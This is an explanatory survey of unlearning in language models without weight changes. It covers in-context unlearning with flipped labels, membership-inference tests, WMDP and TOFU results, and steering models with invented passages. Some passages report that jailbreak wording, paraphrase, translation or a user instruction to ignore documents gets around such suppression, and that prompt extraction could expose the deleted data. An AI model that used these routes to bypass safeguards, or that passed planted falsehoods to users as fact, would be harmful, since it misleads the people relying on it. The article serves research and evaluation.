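# Unlearning without access to model weights: the scaling and consistency problems of in-context unlearning and steering with fictitious data

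## What does it mean to make a model forget without changing its weights?

A large language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, using billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts over an enormous body of writing. Whatever the model has learned about a person, a novel or a virus is mixed with everything else in those weights, so nobody can delete it like a row in a database. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model, or the system around it, so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been used in training. Most unlearning methods alter the weights. A smaller group leaves them unchanged and instead modifies the prompt or the documents that accompany it, checks questions and answers, or adjusts the scores from which the system picks each word.

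### The retrained model as the ideal

The forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as making the altered model behave approximately like one trained on the retain set alone. Researchers judge unlearning against this second model, called the retrained model.

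If *A* is the training procedure, *D* is all the training data and *F* is the forget set, then the original model is *A*(*D*) and the retrained model is *A*(*D* − *F*). Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as the weights from *A*(*D* − *F*). Agreeing with the retrained model on a finite list of test prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

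A method that leaves the weights unchanged cannot meet this definition, unless the forget set had no effect to begin with. It has to aim for a behavioural version, in which the whole system, including prompt and filters, answers as the retrained model would. This doesn't always mean saying "I don't know", because a retrained model may guess when asked about a person absent from its training data, and it may answer correctly if the retain set contains the same fact in another document.

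Actual retraining is rarely an option. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces early attempts to reduce the computation it requires, such as splitting the data into shards, training a separate sub-model on each, and retraining only the sub-model that saw the deleted item. This approach requires a special training pipeline from the start and a lot of storage, and it doesn't help with a model that has already been trained without that pipeline. Xu and colleagues also point out that a request often names a fact, and nobody knows which training records the model learned it from.

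### Why anyone would leave the weights alone

Some of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions that include freedom of expression and legal claims. Whether the right applies to a trained model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data-protection regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. If a developer broke the law while building a model, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or retrain the model, according to *EDPB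 Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

Copyright is a second source of unlearning requests. Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, and *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) presents unlearning as one way to answer a takedown demand without retraining. Safety is a third source. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove knowledge from models that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, so the target is a whole area of expertise rather than a list of documents.

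The main reason for not changing a model's weights is that many people who want it to forget something do not have them. A company that builds a product on a rented model reaches it through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back. For owners, changing the weights can require more expensive hardware. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran their prompt-based method for a model with 7 billion weights on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, while gradient ascent, the standard weight-changing method, needed one with 80 GB. They suggest using the prompt as a patch until the owner can update or retrain the model.

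A prompt or a filter can suppress information, so that the model doesn't state it, but removal would mean that the information no longer affects the model at all. Pan and Wang (2026), who built one of the more successful filters in *ICCU*, acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the weights, though they add that methods that change the weights often only suppress it too. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) left in-context unlearning out of their *TOFU* benchmark partly because they think it gives no real privacy under the right to be forgotten. How much this matters depends on the motive for unlearning. A publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a novel may be satisfied with suppression, but a person with a legal claim to erasure has much less reason to be. For weapons knowledge, whether suppression is enough depends on how hard it is to get around.

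### Three levels of access

What an operator can do depends on what the operator can reach.

| Access | What the operator sees | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| API-only | The final text of each answer | The prompt, the retrieved documents, a filter before or after the model |
| Grey-box | The text and the output probabilities | All of the above, and the choice of each next word |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity as well | Everything, the weights included |

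An operator with API-only access can still control what the model sees and which answers reach the user. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before every user's message, can hold rules, altered examples or invented facts. Many products also search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt, and the operator chooses what that store contains. A separate filter can check whether a question or answer relates to the forget set and, if so, block or redirect it.

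Grey-box access also lets an operator see the scores, called logits, that a model assigns to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The system turns these scores into probabilities, and the operator can adjust the scores before a token is chosen. Lizzo and Heck describe a method that trains a small helper model to remember the forget set, then subtracts the helper's logits from the main model's, so that words favoured only by the forgotten data become less likely. The main model's weights don't change, but the operator has to run two models.

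The literature often calls both of these settings "black-box", even though a method that needs logits is useless to a customer who receives only text. Li and colleagues, for instance, assume that an attacker with API access sees logits as well as text, so it helps to check which setting a paper means.

### In-context learning

Prompt-based methods work because language models pick up patterns from the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt consists of these two lines:

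> Dull and far too long: negative
> A joy from start to finish:

A capable model continues with "positive". It infers from one worked example that the text after the colon should give the reviewer's verdict, without being trained on this task or having any weights changed. This is in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the example stays in the prompt. Worked examples can improve performance substantially. In an early test reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored about 37.7% on a broad exam with no worked examples and 43.9% with up to five.

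If a model can learn from examples in its prompt, such examples can perhaps also override what it learned in training. In-context unlearning (ICUL), the method of Pawelczyk and colleagues, puts the items to be forgotten in the prompt with changed labels, alongside correctly labelled examples.

### Two meanings of "fictitious"

The word "fictitious" has two largely unrelated uses in this field. In one, an operator uses invented data to steer the model. For example, an operator who wants a model to stop giving a real person's birthplace might put a made-up town in the prompt, so that the model answers from the prompt instead of from its training. "Fictitious data steering" is a convenient label for this rather than an established name for one method.

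In the other use, the invented material is what the model is supposed to forget. The TOFU benchmark uses invented authors. Researchers first teach a model about them and then try to make it forget some of them. Because these authors appear nowhere else, the experimenter knows exactly where the model learned each fact. One experiment can combine both uses by testing whether an invented answer can hide an invented author's biography.

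### TOFU, WMDP and MMLU

Three sets of questions supply most of the numbers in this literature.

TOFU contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction). The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. Model utility, a score from 0 to 1 for everything outside the forget set, should stay high. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. It should exceed 0.05, which means the test finds no significant difference between the two models.

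That comparison requires output probabilities, so papers on API-only methods tend to report simpler measures, such as the share of questions refused or the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the true one (ROUGE, also from 0 to 1). The target for overlap is not zero, since Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had learned anything about the authors and 0.98 afterwards. The test sets are also small. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 40, 200 and 400 forget questions for the three tasks, with 400 questions on retained authors, 100 on real authors and 117 on world facts.

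WMDP is a set of four-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover topics closely related to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive details. Guessing scores 25%, which is the target after unlearning. The original paper describes 4,157 questions; the three subsets that Pan and Wang used total 3,668.

MMLU, the exam on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing gives 25%, and they put expert level at roughly 89.8%. Researchers use MMLU in unlearning experiments to check for side effects, so a good score is the one the model had before unlearning.

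WMDP and MMLU scores are informative only when read together. Li and colleagues used a method that changes the weights to lower Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. When Pan and Wang applied gradient ascent to a different model, Qwen3-14B, its biosecurity score fell further, from 79.6% to 25.5%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 74.7% to 23.9%. The model had lost the dangerous knowledge along with nearly everything else MMLU could detect. There is a separate dispute over whether even a good pair of scores shows forgetting or just a change in answers.

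### Scalability and consistency

Two properties decide whether a method that works in a demonstration would work in a product, and both are measurable.

Scalability is how a method's resource use, accuracy and error change as the number of forget requests and queries grows. Researchers can measure it by keeping the model and method fixed, increasing the number of items to forget, and recording at each step the time or text each query uses, the accuracy on everything else, and the share of forgotten items that still appear in the model's answers. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that ICUL scaled poorly on a model that answers reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset. Accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 68.7% with 5 items to forget, and from 72.2% to 60.3% with 10. On simpler tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, accuracy held up much better even at 20 items, so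 the task matters as well as the number of requests. Still, every request lengthens the prompt, and Pawelczyk and colleagues call larger deletion requests infeasible with their design.

Consistency means that the same item stays forgotten across different wordings, languages, indirect questions and repeated runs, while unrelated answers stay unchanged. It combines two criteria that *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) lists separately. Generalizability means that forgetting carries over to other ways of expressing the same content, and locality means that harmless abilities are preserved. Researchers can measure consistency by asking for the same fact in many forms and counting how often the model doesn't reveal it, with unrelated questions as a control.

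Pan and Wang ran a test of this kind on a filter from earlier work, a simple classifier that they trained to recognise and refuse the 40 questions about two TOFU authors. It refused all 40 in the original English, 38 when they paraphrased the questions, and 32 when they translated them into French, but only 13 in Portuguese and 8 in Russian. It also refused nearly 10% of the English questions about authors it was supposed to leave alone. Pan and Wang's own filter refused at least 38 of the 40 in every version, so the drop is a fault of that classifier and not of filters in general. But someone who had tested only the original English questions would have picked the classifier.

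## How does in-context unlearning work, and what did its first test show?

Pawelczyk and colleagues released in-context unlearning (ICUL) in 2023 and presented it the next year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They designed it for a fairly narrow situation in which a company has fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Someone then asks the company to delete a few of those examples. The company still has them but can't update the model's weights.

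### Building the prompt

Let *K* be the number of items to forget. The operator starts the prompt with those *K* items, each with a wrong label. If there are only two labels, that means swapping one for the other. If there are more, the operator picks a wrong one at random. Then come *L* other training examples, chosen at random, with their correct labels. The query goes last, and the model predicts the label that follows it. For film reviews, with *K* = 2 and *L* = 4, the full prompt could look like this:

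> A tender story that stays with you: negative  
> Two hours of noise and no plot: positive  
> The two leads are charming together: positive  
> I checked my watch every ten minutes: negative  
> Sharp writing and a perfect ending: positive  
> The effects look cheap and so does the script: negative  
> A tender story that stays with you:

The first two lines are the reviews to forget, with their labels flipped from the training data, where the first was "positive" and the second "negative". The next four lines have correct labels. The last line is the query, which here repeats the first review to test whether the model has forgotten it. In ordinary use, the query could be any review, and the six lines above it would stay the same. The prompt contains no instruction to forget or ignore anything. For question answering, the operator pairs each question to be forgotten with a random answer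 from elsewhere in the dataset.

ICUL is meant to remove only the extra confidence in the first review's label that the model gained from training on it. A model that was never trained on "A tender story that stays with you" would still classify it as positive, so the aim is not to make the model label it negative.

The prompt also needs correct examples, because flipped labels alone tend to overcorrect, making the model less sure of the forgotten review than a model that never saw it. The model may also start mislabelling other reviews, since every example in the prompt pairs praise with "negative". Correct examples counteract both effects. Finding the right number takes trial and error, and Pawelczyk and colleagues tried two, four and six.

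### The LiRA-Forget test

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured forgetting by turning the comparison with a retrained model into a guessing game. A tester receives a model that, with equal probability, either was never trained on the item or was trained on it and then unlearned it. The tester has to guess which. If unlearning worked perfectly, the tester can do no better than chance.

The tester's evidence is how confident the model is in the item's true label. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured this with the score

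*s* = log *p*(true label) − log *p*(any other word).

A model that gives the true label a probability of 90% scores about 2.2, and one that gives it 50% scores 0. A high score alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a review, because some reviews are so plain that every model gives their true label a high probability. The tester therefore needs to know, for each review, the typical scores of models that were never trained on it and of models that were trained on it and then unlearned it.

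Shadow models supply this information. These are extra copies of the model that the experimenter fine-tunes on different random samples of the data, so that some copies see a given forget set and others don't. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ten, arranged so that five saw each forget set and five did not. They applied ICUL to the five that had seen it and recorded the scores, then recorded the scores of the other five with no unlearning. They fitted a bell curve to each group. If *f*₁ is the curve for unlearned models and *f*₀ the curve for models that never saw the item, the tester computes the likelihood ratio

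Λ = *f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*).

For a forget set with several items, the tester multiplies the *f*₁ values and divides by the product of the *f*₀ values. A ratio far above 1 suggests an unlearned model. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test detects unlearned models more often than a cut-off on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA-Forget approximates that ratio using only the scores on the forget set. It is named after LiRA, an existing attack that guesses in a similar way whether a model trained on a record. LiRA-Forget instead tests whether the model trained on the record and then unlearned it.

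Overcorrection counts as failure too, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose models that never saw a review score 1 on average, models that trained on it score 2, and every bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. Without unlearning, a typical score of 2 is about 7 times likelier to come from a model that saw the review than from one that didn't. If flipped labels push the average down to −1, a typical score of −1 is nearly 3,000 times likelier to come from an unlearned model than from one that never saw the review. The tester can do no better than chance only if ICUL brings the average back to 1 with the same spread, because every score is then equally likely to come from either kind of model.

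Pawelczyk and colleagues reported the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01. The tester sets the cut-off to wrongly flag 1% of the models that never saw the item, and the detection rate is the share of unlearned models flagged at the same cut-off. Perfect unlearning would give a detection rate of 1%. For comparison, they ran the original LiRA on the model with no unlearning and called this the baseline.

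A weakness of the test is that it fits each bell curve to only five scores. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2023) developed nearly the same test for image classifiers at about the same time, and used 256 shadow models. A tester with a poor estimate of the two curves will often do little better than chance, even if the model has forgotten nothing. So a detection rate near 1% from ten shadow models is weaker evidence of forgetting than the same rate from 256.

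The test also needs output probabilities, so a customer with API-only access could use ICUL but could not run LiRA-Forget to check whether it had worked.

### Film reviews, product reviews and news

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned Bloom models with between 560 million and 7.1 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2, on samples of 25,000 examples from each dataset. The main classification datasets were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), Amazon product reviews, and AG News (news articles to be sorted into four topics). Each request was to unlearn 1, 5, 10 or 20 items.

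The main comparison was with gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the forgotten examples less likely. The paper describes it as the only baseline then available for language models. On the Bloom model with 1.1 billion weights, ICUL had the lower detection rate in 14 of 16 comparisons. The count presumably includes the Yelp reviews in an appendix, since four request sizes on four datasets would make 16. ICUL also always did better than leaving the model unchanged.

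Gradient ascent was not a strong baseline, though. With 5 and 10 items, it left the model easier to detect than no unlearning at all. Its recommended learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, usually gave poor results, so Pawelczyk and colleagues tried four rates and reported the best result. They also reported ICUL's results with the number of correct examples that worked best. Someone handling a real deletion request would have to choose that number without shadow models to test it on.

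Gradient ascent had higher accuracy than ICUL for small requests. The gap narrowed at 10 items, and at 20 gradient ascent's accuracy fell sharply while ICUL's stayed about the same. On the Amazon reviews, ICUL's accuracy stayed within 1% of the untouched model's.

Accuracy held up surprisingly well at 20 items. ICUL never used more than six correct examples, so at least 20 of the 26 examples in such a prompt had wrong labels. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned the task from 25,000 fine-tuning examples, so the prompt had only a limited effect. Earlier research on in-context learning, which Pawelczyk and colleagues cite, is consistent with this: one group found that the correctness of labels in a prompt hardly affects classification, and another found that only larger models change their answers to match flipped labels. But ICUL needs only a small drop in confidence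 on a few items, not a changed answer.

Larger models did somewhat better. With 10 items to forget from SST-2, ICUL's improvement over the baseline rose from about 42% for the smallest Bloom model to 54% for the largest, and accuracy rose from 86.1% at 560 million weights to 89% at 3 billion. Llama-2 gave similar results to Bloom with 1, 10 and 20 items to forget.

ICUL needed at most half the memory of gradient ascent but answered more slowly. On Llama-2, a query took 0.42 seconds with one item to forget, 0.57 with five, 0.99 with ten and 1.64 with twenty. After gradient ascent, a query took 0.40 seconds however many items the model had unlearned. With ICUL, the model must reprocess the whole prompt for every query, including queries unrelated to the forgotten items.

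### Question answering

The results were less comfortable on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset. This table sets the accuracy figures given earlier beside the detection rates:

| Items to forget | Accuracy without ICUL | Accuracy with ICUL | Detection rate without ICUL | Detection rate with ICUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.0% | 68.7% | 2.41% | 1.83% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 60.3% | 2.47% | 1.40% |

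The paper's text reports accuracy losses of 5.5% and 16.7%, but the table shows drops of 3.3 and 11.9 percentage points, or 4.6% and 16.5% of the starting accuracy. The differences are small and don't change the conclusion.

They also report that ICUL reduced leakage by 24% for 5 items and 43% for 10. These percentages compare the detection rates directly, but even perfect unlearning would leave a detection rate of 1%, so it makes more sense to measure the reduction in the excess above 1%. ICUL removed about 41% of that excess with 5 items and 73% with 10. The larger request therefore produced better forgetting on this test, but with a much larger loss of accuracy.

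Detection rates were also low before any unlearning, when the tester caught only about 2.4% of the models that had trained on the forgotten items, against the 1% expected from chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a tester can hardly detect training data in the original model, it is difficult to show that unlearning achieved anything, and doing nothing would be a reasonable choice. On SQuAD the trace was detectable but small, so the experiment shows ICUL removing part of a faint signal. It doesn't show whether ICUL could hide something the model had memorised thoroughly.

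### Which parts of the prompt matter

Pawelczyk and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using the Bloom model with 1.1 billion weights and a single film review to forget. They measured the tester's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which combines results across all possible cut-offs. An AUC of 0.5 means the tester does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right.

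With no unlearning, the AUC was 0.58. With ICUL and only two correct examples, it rose to 0.67. The flipped label had lowered the model's confidence too far, which made the model easier to pick out than if the operator had done nothing. In practice, someone who looked only at the model's answers would see less confidence in the forgotten review and could easily mistake that for success. Four or six correct examples gave the best results.

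Next they kept the forgotten review in the prompt with its correct label, which made the prompt ordinary in-context learning. The tester then did clearly better than it had against ICUL, so the flipped label was necessary.

The last variation kept the flipped label but attached it to a randomly chosen training review instead of the one to be forgotten. Standard ICUL did substantially better at false-positive rates of 1% and below, so its effect depends at least partly on having the forgotten review itself in the prompt, and not only on slightly disturbing the model's predictions.

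This is good evidence that the method affects the item specifically. The method also requires the operator to use a prompt that contains every item anyone has asked to delete. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up record for Alice, which lists her net worth, her zip code and a score that ICUL changes from "Positive" to "Neutral". If Alice asked for her record to be deleted, the operator would have to keep it on file and place it, including her name and net worth, before every query from every user.

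### What the first test left out

The choice of tasks favored ICUL. The forgotten items came from the fine-tuning data, so the experimenters knew exactly which records to put in the prompt. Such a list is seldom available for pretraining, the first and much longer stage, in which a model reads a large part of the internet. In the forgetting tests, the query also repeated the forgotten item exactly as it appeared, with a wrong label, a few lines earlier in the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so their results don't show whether the effect extends to them.

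The test also involved little secret information. A model that has never read a particular film review can still tell that it is positive, so unlearning the review only has to make the model slightly less sure of its judgement. To forget a person's address or a dangerous laboratory method, the unlearned model has to withhold a fact, because a retrained model wouldn't know it. SQuAD is no closer to this case, because the passage given to the model already contains the answer.

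Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. They rule out larger deletion requests with the current design, and they write that it is unclear how to use or evaluate ICUL for open-ended text. They want shorter prompts, to reduce the time per query, and better ones, to avoid accuracy losses like those on SQuAD. They also say an attacker might be able to extract the prompt, and with it the data that was supposed to be removed. ICUL's main attraction is that it needs little computing, but their test, LiRA-Forget, requires many fine-tuned copies of the model. They estimate that repeating their main comparison would take about 1,800 hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics card. They still advise anyone using ICUL to run the test, since the method can fail if the prompt has too few correct examples.

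### Later tests of ICUL

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, still describes ICUL as efficient, with good performance. Researchers who ran it on harder tasks mostly found otherwise. But they were proposing their own methods and used ICUL as a baseline, so they had little reason to look for the best prompt. They also adapted it to tasks it wasn't designed for. Their results are better read as what a quick implementation achieves than as the most ICUL can do.

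Nobody has shown that the original ICUL method works for requests much larger than 20 items. In *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024) note that methods of this kind are limited in how much they can unlearn, though they did not run ICUL themselves. Their experiment suggests how large a realistic request might be. They set out to forget every training review in SST-2, the same film-review data, that mentioned certain named people. That came to 1,425 reviews, about 70 times the largest request in the ICUL paper. Later prompt-based methods, such as the one by Pan and Wang, avoid copying every item into the prompt by relying on general refusal rules.

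*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ICUL handles changes of wording on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. It measured how often ICUL on Llama-3.1-8B recognised that a question was about one of the authors to forget. With 10 such authors, ICUL recognised 77.0% of the questions. Altering the questions with jailbreak prompts, which are wordings designed to get around a model's restrictions, cut that figure by more than half, to 32.0%. Doubling the number of authors to 20 barely changed the results, which were 77.8% and 31.4%.

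Knowledge from pretraining turned out to be partly within reach. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, ran ICUL on WMDP, the multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, with no fine-tuning beforehand. This table gives accuracy in per cent before and after ICUL, with MMLU as the check for side effects:

| Model | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 44.9 | 44.3 → 33.1 | 45.8 → 15.9 | 54.1 → 44.5 |
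| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6 → 46.0 | 57.8 → 39.2 | 60.5 → 24.8 | 79.5 → 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8 → 38.6 | 74.0 → 49.2 | 66.5 → 24.6 | 84.7 → 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6 → 33.2 | 69.9 → 31.5 | 67.5 → 23.3 | 84.5 → 79.9 |

These drops are large, yet the two biggest models lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU. Most of the scores remain above the 25% that guessing would give, so the models were still using some of what they knew. Zephyr failed differently, scoring 15.9% on cybersecurity. A model can score that far below chance either by recognising the correct options and avoiding them or by giving answers that don't fit the format. If Zephyr was avoiding them, this is the overcorrection that Pawelczyk and colleagues saw with too few correct examples.

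Wang, Guo and colleagues may not have used quite the original prompt in this experiment. Their printed sample has a heading saying that the labels below it are intentionally flipped. The original prompt had no such heading, which a capable model could take as an instruction. They also found that ICUL weakened when they disguised the questions, for instance with role play or synonyms. They attribute this to the prompt's examples, which cover only the unaltered forget set.

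ICUL did worst on open-ended questions. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) chose 100 topics from Wikipedia, wrote five questions about each, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers still revealed the topic. ICUL succeeded on 5.8% of the questions when tested on GPT-4o, 4.6% on Gemini and 13.8% on Llama-2-7b-chat. When the researchers rephrased the questions, success fell to 4.1%, 3.0% and 8.7%. The test was hard for ICUL because the examples in its prompt covered the same topics but never included the test questions. That is realistic, though, since people who ask about a forgotten topic will seldom use the operator's wording.

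Wang, Zhu and colleagues also ran a test closer to ICUL's original purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 2,000 question-and-answer pairs, then gave it the beginnings of those texts to see whether it would complete them. ICUL prevented completion in 20.7% of cases and gradient ascent in 75.8%, reversing the ranking from the first test. But gradient ascent also lowered the model's already modest MMLU score from 35.2% to 28.5%, while ICUL left it unchanged.

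They also ran a membership test, which looks for statistical signs that a text was in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 4.1% of the forgotten texts before unlearning and 2.2% after ICUL. By this measure, which is related to LiRA-Forget, ICUL removed more than half of the excess over the 1% expected by chance, but the model still revealed the answer about four times out of five. Besides accuracy, the original paper reported only the statistical kind of success.

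Open questions are difficult partly because the recipe's first step is to flip a label. A film review has an opposite label, but the question of where someone was born has no opposite answer, so the operator has to supply a false one.

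## How is invented information used to steer a model away from what it knows?

In fictitious data steering, the operator gives the model a false account of a person, book or event to use in its answers. This is a bigger intervention than flipping a film review's label, which only has to lower the model's confidence a little.

The closest published method is MUNICH, short for "machine unlearning with in-context hallucinations" (made-up statements), from an anonymous conference submission titled *Your Hallucinations can Actually Help*. The submission first shows that plain instructions to unlearn a subject have limited effect. GPT-4 answered 98.3% of a set of questions about Marvel's superheroes correctly, and still answered 80.0% correctly after being told to unlearn the subject. For the Harry Potter books, the instruction lowered its score only from 95.0% to 81.7%. The submission speculates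 that a model trained to please people has trouble concealing a fact when it has nothing to offer in its place.

MUNICH steers a model away from what it knows by giving it false information to use instead. When a question arrives, GPT-4 picks the topics it touches from the list of topics to forget. A model then writes about 50 words of false information relevant to the question. The answering model receives this passage, labelled as new knowledge that updates the old, and answers the question.

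### Moving the Sistine Chapel to Florence

In the submission's main example, the invented passage moves the Sistine Chapel from Vatican City to Florence. Suppose an operator uses that passage and users ask three questions:

| Question | Answer from training | Answer that fits the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the Sistine Chapel? | Vatican City | Florence |
| Where can I see the ceiling that Michelangelo painted? | Vatican City | Florence |
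| Which river is closest to the Sistine Chapel? | The Tiber | The Arno |

The direct question is easy because the passage contains the answer. The paraphrase doesn't name the chapel, so a system that looks for the name before adding the passage may not add it, and the model will then give the true answer. The passage mentions no river, so to answer the river question the model has to combine the invented location with what it learned about Florence in training. If it answers "the Tiber", it reveals that the chapel is in or near Rome.

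Facts the operator hasn't replaced can also contradict the invention. The model still knows that cardinals elect popes in the Sistine Chapel and that papal elections take place in the Vatican. A user who asks about papal elections and then about the chapel could get contradictory answers. The operator could rewrite the facts about papal elections too, but those are connected to other facts.

MUNICH may also give inconsistent answers because it writes a new passage for every question. Its instructions for writing the passage don't include earlier inventions, so the chapel could be in Florence for one user and in Milan for the next. The submission includes no test for this. An account that the operator writes once and stores would avoid the inconsistency, but it can't cover every question.

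On 11 real topics, the invented passages worked much better than instructions. The overlap between GPT-4's answers and the true ones (ROUGE) was 0.93 with no intervention, 0.84 with an instruction to forget and 0.23 with MUNICH's invented passages. On 14 invented people, the scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.43. GPT-4 had never learned about these people in training, so the prompt included their true biographies next to the false passage. According to the submission, this probably made the task harder. A product that retrieves real documents could have the same difficulty.

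In the submission's breakdown of 660 answers about the real topics, 110 (17%) still contained the true fact. Of these 110 failures, 71 came from the 191 cases where the supposedly false passage itself contained the true fact. In the other 469 cases, the model still gave the true fact 39 times (8%), though some of these may have been lucky guesses because half the questions were multiple-choice. An operator could prevent many of the failures by checking each passage for the true answer before using it, but would then have to store the true answer.

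### The prompt against the training

A model's prompt and its weights can make different next words more likely. The invented passage raises the score of "Florence", while what the model learned in training raises the score of "Vatican". Researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that determine whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory. They found attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, that seemed to favour one or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads could switch roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changed only slightly. Even someone with access to the weights may therefore not find a dependable way to control which one the model uses.

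In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models follow a document that conflicts with their own knowledge. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and birthplaces, along with documents that contained the answers, and then altered the answers in the documents. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. GPT-4o kept its correct answer 32.7% of the time and Claude Opus 58.5%, which would reveal the fact if the document were meant to hide it. The remaining responses matched neither answer.

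The more confident a model was in its own answer, the less often it followed the document. Each extra 10 percentage points of probability on its own answer lowered that rate by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This is a problem for unlearning, because the facts a model has memorised best are also the ones it is most likely to reveal.

Models were also more likely to follow invented information when it was plausible. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used for agitation, was 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Wu and colleagues also tested names that were slightly changed (Bob Green became Rob Greene), more heavily changed (Bilgorn Grevalle) and comical (Blob Lawnface). The models followed the invented names less as the names became less realistic.

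An absurd invention can even lead a model to the correct answer. Without a document, GPT-4o wrongly said that Ivan Rybovalov came from Kharkiv. When given a document that listed his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol. It also turned "Sandy Bubbleyumya" into Sandy Gumulya, the real name of a tennis player it had failed to identify on its own. The distorted names, or the text around them, presumably gave it enough of a hint.

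Newer models follow false context more readily, at least when it is simple. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of these facts were ones the models didn't know anyway, since without the sentence they answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly. But the results were almost the same for famous subjects. This table covers the third of the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

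| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had stated its own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

The middle column matters for conversations. If the operator's system misses a user's first question and the model gives the true answer, a false passage added to the second question will work less well for most models. Even when it works, the user will have seen both the true answer and the false one.

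The last column uses only 33 questions per model, but the effect is very large. It suggests that a user might undo the steering by asking the model to ignore any documents and rely on its training. But Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the operator uses one to instruct the model to follow the passage and the user asks for the opposite.

Instructions worked less well in Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025). *Task Matters* first identified answers that a model gave consistently across different wordings, then showed the model passages and told it to use only its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages were genuine texts on questions with more than one acceptable answer, and were probably harder to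 dismiss than a single sentence about a film director.

Sun and colleagues also tried the reverse instruction, to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its prior knowledge than when the passage matched it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models followed a similar instruction every time, but the false sentences usually gave believable answers, such as the name of another real person. An operator who tells the model to rely on the invented passage still has to avoid absurd claims.

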